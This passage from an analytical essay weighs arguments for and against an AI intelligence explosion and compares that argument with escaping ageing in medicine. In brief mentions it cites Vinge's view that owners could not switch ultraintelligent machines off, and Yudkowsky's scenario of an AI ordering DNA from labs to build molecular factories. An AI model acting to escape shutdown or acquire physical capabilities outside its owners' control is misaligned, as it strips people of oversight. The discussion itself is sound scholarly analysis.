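Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that shrinking gains approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument already excludes shrinking gains, because it defines each step as at least a fixed size. That answers the charge of a logical error but leaves open whether machines could keep taking such steps. Chalmers agrees that this is the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 responses to his article focused on it.

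A teacher at one of his talks parodied Good's argument by defining a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of the job, the parody went, a superteacher could train still better ones, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". The logic is the same, yet nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the human brain limits how good any of them can become. Defenders of Good's argument have to show that designing machines differs from teaching in both respects. The second difference is easier to show, because a designer can give the next machine more memory or a different structure.

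The proportionality thesis also leaves out time. Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines shorten each design cycle. In his example combining the two, each machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, so infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years.

These two explosions correspond to the two conditions in Ord's theorem. The 10% gains make the total improvement unlimited, and the doubling of speed gives the cycle times a finite total. How much each matters depends on the shortest possible cycle:

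| Time per generation | Time to 100 times human level |
|---|---|
| Always two years | 98 years |
| Halves each time, but never falls below one month | 7.5 years |
| Halves each time without limit | Just under 4 years |

The last row requires impossibly short design cycles, as Solomonoff's schedule did. The middle row avoids them and still fits easily within Chalmers's "decades", so his conclusion holds without a mathematical singularity.

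The argument might hold even without acceleration. In the earlier example with returns to research of 0.7, software became 32 times as efficient in 300 days even as progress slowed. But efficiency measures how many copies a computer can run, while AI++ requires each copy to be far more intelligent, or a large group of copies to achieve the equivalent.

Hanson raised the opposite objection, that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He noted that average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade and that culture keeps developing, so ordinary progress should eventually produce the same result. Chalmers replied that three points a decade amounts to only 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but not AI++. Without feedback, or at least a much faster starting pace, progress would not meet the time limits in his premises.

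### How large the returns might be

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restates the problem by asking how much additional intelligence a machine gets back when it invests its intelligence in improving its own hardware and algorithms. He compares this return to a nuclear reactor's multiplication factor, k, the average number of further neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

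The first artificial reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling was slow enough to control only because 0.6% of the neutrons came from later decays instead of directly from the splitting atoms. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

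Yudkowsky warns that uranium isn't intelligent and that he offers the comparison only as a simple starting point. The comparison still illustrates why cycle time matters. With k fixed, growth is exponential in both versions of the reactor, and the delay accounts for the enormous difference in speed. In AI, gains that require new chip factories resemble the delayed neutrons, while a program that rewrites its own software could reinvest its gains almost at once.

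He describes three possibilities:

| Return on reinvested intelligence | Main argument for it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 1 | Most hard problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain | A "fizzle": machines do little that people can't do more cheaply |
| Slightly above 1 | The world economy already reinvests its discoveries, and it grows roughly exponentially | A "combustion": growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy |
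| Far above 1 | Evolution improved the brains of human ancestors without exponentially growing effort | An "explosion": one system improves itself very quickly |

A numerical example illustrates the argument for a fizzle. Suppose 1,000 units of thinking about how to improve yield the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9 units. Reinvesting those gives the logarithm of 1,006.9, which is only 0.007 higher, so the process practically stops after one round.

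Yudkowsky favours high returns. He argues that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence didn't become drastically harder to reach along that path. He admits this is heavily simplified. Even if it is correct, it shows only how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and engineers may find different steps difficult. It also covers only the range up to human level, whereas the explosion has to happen above it.

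He also argues that farming, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries, but nobody could use those discoveries to enlarge their brain or speed up its neurons. An AI system could do the equivalent, so its growth should be faster than anything in the economic record. This is a good reason not to treat past growth rates as a limit on machines. It doesn't establish that the added feedback is strong enough for runaway growth, and the best estimate of the feedback in AI research so far is below the level required.

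In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a formula for the same question. The rate at which intelligence improves equals the effort put into improving it (optimisation power) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). Once a machine does most of the work of improving itself, that effort rises with its intelligence.

If effort is proportional to the machine's intelligence, A, growth depends on how difficulty changes as A rises. If difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. If difficulty rises with the square root of A, the feedback exponent is 0.5 and growth is slower than exponential. If difficulty falls as A rises, growth is singular. Jones's equation is a special case of the formula, with difficulty proportional to A^(β−1). Bostrom's ratio therefore shows that the disagreement is about how difficulty changes, which someone still has to measure.

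In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom defends them well enough to overcome the reasons for doubt.

The falling research productivity, bottlenecks and physical limits described earlier all support such doubts. The steady rather than accelerating rise in computers' chess ratings is weaker evidence, because it depends on the choice of scale. The right scale depends on how an improvement affects the next round of research, which a chess rating doesn't measure. Chalmers likewise acknowledges that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled one, so he requires a measure close to the ordinary meaning of "intelligence".

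Defenders also reply that an intelligence explosion doesn't have to go on forever. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it as a fairly rapid chain of events that leads from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Growth that stops at a physical limit can still meet this definition if the limit is high enough. The reply is strong against objections based on ultimate limits but weak against those based on bottlenecks and diminishing returns, which can take effect near human level.

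Chalmers responds to the objection about diminishing returns by arguing that small differences in design ability can lead to much larger differences in what gets designed. A designer who only refines an existing method is like a climber who goes uphill at every step and gets stuck on a low hill. A more intelligent designer might see a higher hill and leap to it. This happened in computing when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. But people found such leaps while research effort was growing quickly, so the history doesn't show that they come often enough to keep gains proportionate.

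He also argues that even if human intelligence is already near its limit, a machine that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of scientists achieved in five years would still be far beyond any person. Vinge was less sure that speed is enough, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's mind running very fast would add up to any human insight. The two differ over whether a large amount of ordinary thinking can replace better thinking. The same distinction separates efficiency from capability in Tadepalli's model of AI research.

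Thorstad's scepticism is well founded where the argument assumes that gains stay proportionate indefinitely. Nobody has shown that they do, and Chalmers says he has no knockdown argument. The claim that machines could get far beyond human level within decades requires much weaker assumptions. It depends on how many large steps remain above human level and how soon returns fall, and the evidence on both is poor.

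### De Grey's comparison

Medicine could pass its own turning point even if none of these assumptions hold. In 2009, de Grey compared the singularity with the Methuselarity, the moment people reach longevity escape velocity. The singularity requires technology to improve at a practically unlimited rate, whereas the Methuselarity requires a modest rate that then declines. In *The Unmasking of True Human Nature* (2009), de Grey therefore expects medicine to reduce the risk of dying from ageing at an accelerating rate, though therapies may not improve at an accelerating rate.

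Although the Methuselarity requires less of technology, he expected it to change human experience more than the singularity would. He assumed that extremely powerful computers would fade into the background of people's lives, while the end of ageing would alter how everyone thinks about the future. In a talk reported by The New Atlantis, he said people would no longer need to transfer their minds to computers to survive, since "squishy stuff will be fine". But he expected them to become more afraid of risk, because someone with a thousand years ahead has far more to lose in a car crash than someone with forty.

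The comparison of rates is correct given the definitions, but the judgement about human experience depends on the assumption about computers. People rarely notice many computers, such as those in cars and washing machines, because they do what their owners want and need no attention. Vinge thought that ultraintelligent machines would no more be humanity's tools than people are the tools of rabbits. If he is right, people could not ignore such machines.

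De Grey's other writing from the same year also counts against the assumption. In *The Unmasking of True Human Nature*, he says superintelligent computers would advance all technological development and help protect people even from asteroids and nearby supernovae. Such computers might be out of sight, but they would determine much of what happened to people. They might also produce the therapies that ended ageing, which would make the Methuselarity one of the singularity's effects. His judgement is most convincing if computers remain obedient and contribute little to medicine, so that longer life is a separate and larger change.

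He also expects the acceleration to end when people lose interest in further progress, as he says happened with flying cars. He thinks every technology will reach that point at roughly the same time, when people are completely satisfied with their lives. This could happen as long as people decide what to develop. In Good's explosion, machines do the designing, so people losing interest would stop it only if the machines' owners could and did turn them off. Vinge thought competition between countries and companies would prevent the owners from doing so.

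### Four processes side by side

| | Medicine against ageing | Chip hardware | AI software | World economy before 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What improves | Repair of the damage that ageing causes | Computation per dollar | Research that a given computer can do | Techniques, and through them the number of people |
| Is the output an input to its own research? | Barely, through longer careers and drug revenue | Partly, through design tools | Increasingly, and fully if AI does all the research | Yes, because more people had more ideas |
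| Kind of condition | Threshold: repair must outpace new damage | Feedback: r above 1, if machines do the design | Feedback: r above 1, with a fixed stock of computers | Feedback: r above land's share of output, about 1/3 |
| May gains come ever more slowly? | Yes, in percentage terms | No, if growth is to run away | No, if growth is to run away | No, if growth is to keep accelerating |
| What stops it | Damage that nobody can repair in time | Factory building and physical limits | Too few experiments, training time, tasks left to people | Parents having fewer children as incomes rose |

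Chips and AI software have the same threshold in the table, and neither reaches it. A technology needs both high returns and a closed loop to do so. Chips have had high returns but no closed loop. AI software is closing the loop, but its returns are lower and less certain.

Medicine's growth condition is easier to meet, but missing it has worse consequences. If the feedback in AI software is slightly too weak, progress continues without running away, and the gains already made remain. If repair permanently stays slightly behind ageing, patients live longer but still die of old age.

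### Where intelligence meets slow experiments

People treat intelligence as special because every kind of research uses it. A better heart drug doesn't help anyone design chips, but a better mind could help design drugs, chips and AI. Improving intelligence might therefore speed up even fields whose own advances don't make later ones faster.

Chalmers states the singularity argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. His argument needs one ability that amplifies itself and a second that people care about and that rises with the first. Programming could be the first, since better programmers can build still better ones. Whether the second ability explodes depends on how closely the two are linked. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

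Medical research is an intermediate case. Much of it is reasoning, which better programs could take over, but some of it is waiting to see what happens to a patient. Vinge offers the best argument that intelligence can shorten the wait. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can imagine the consequences of an action first, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still could gain a similar advantage over people.

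Simulation works well when we already know the rules. A program can test a million chess positions or circuit layouts without moving a piece or making a chip. Nobody knows the rules of human ageing well enough for that. A simulation of a 150-year-old would mostly return the assumptions that went into it, because there has never been a 150-year-old to check it against.

Yudkowsky tries to avoid slow experiments in his explosion scenario. The machine works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. But if every round needs one delivery, even a 72-hour turnaround allows at most about 120 rounds a year, so this part of the process can't produce singular growth. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures, yet new drugs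 still have to go through years of trials.

Kurzweil expected advances in computing to speed up medicine. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter that shares its title with Amodei's essay, he claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40. Technology could not do this by then, even though computers had improved enormously. One failed forecast doesn't rule out a later success, but it shows that progress in computing is a poor guide to how fast medicine will advance.

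Intelligence can still get more out of each experiment. About 40% of drugs pass phase II trials. If a machine understood disease well enough to choose only drugs that would pass, the same number of trials would yield 2.5 times as many successes, though no trial would finish sooner. More intelligence couldn't raise the pass rate further, because every drug would already pass.

Such a one-off gain changes little in a feedback loop, since each further doubling would be as hard as before, but it counts fully toward reaching a threshold. If life expectancy at 65 rose in proportion to the number of successful drugs, the present gain of about one month a year would become two and a half months. Escape velocity requires 8.6 months a year, so the machine would also have to find better kinds of treatment or help companies run more than three times as many trials.
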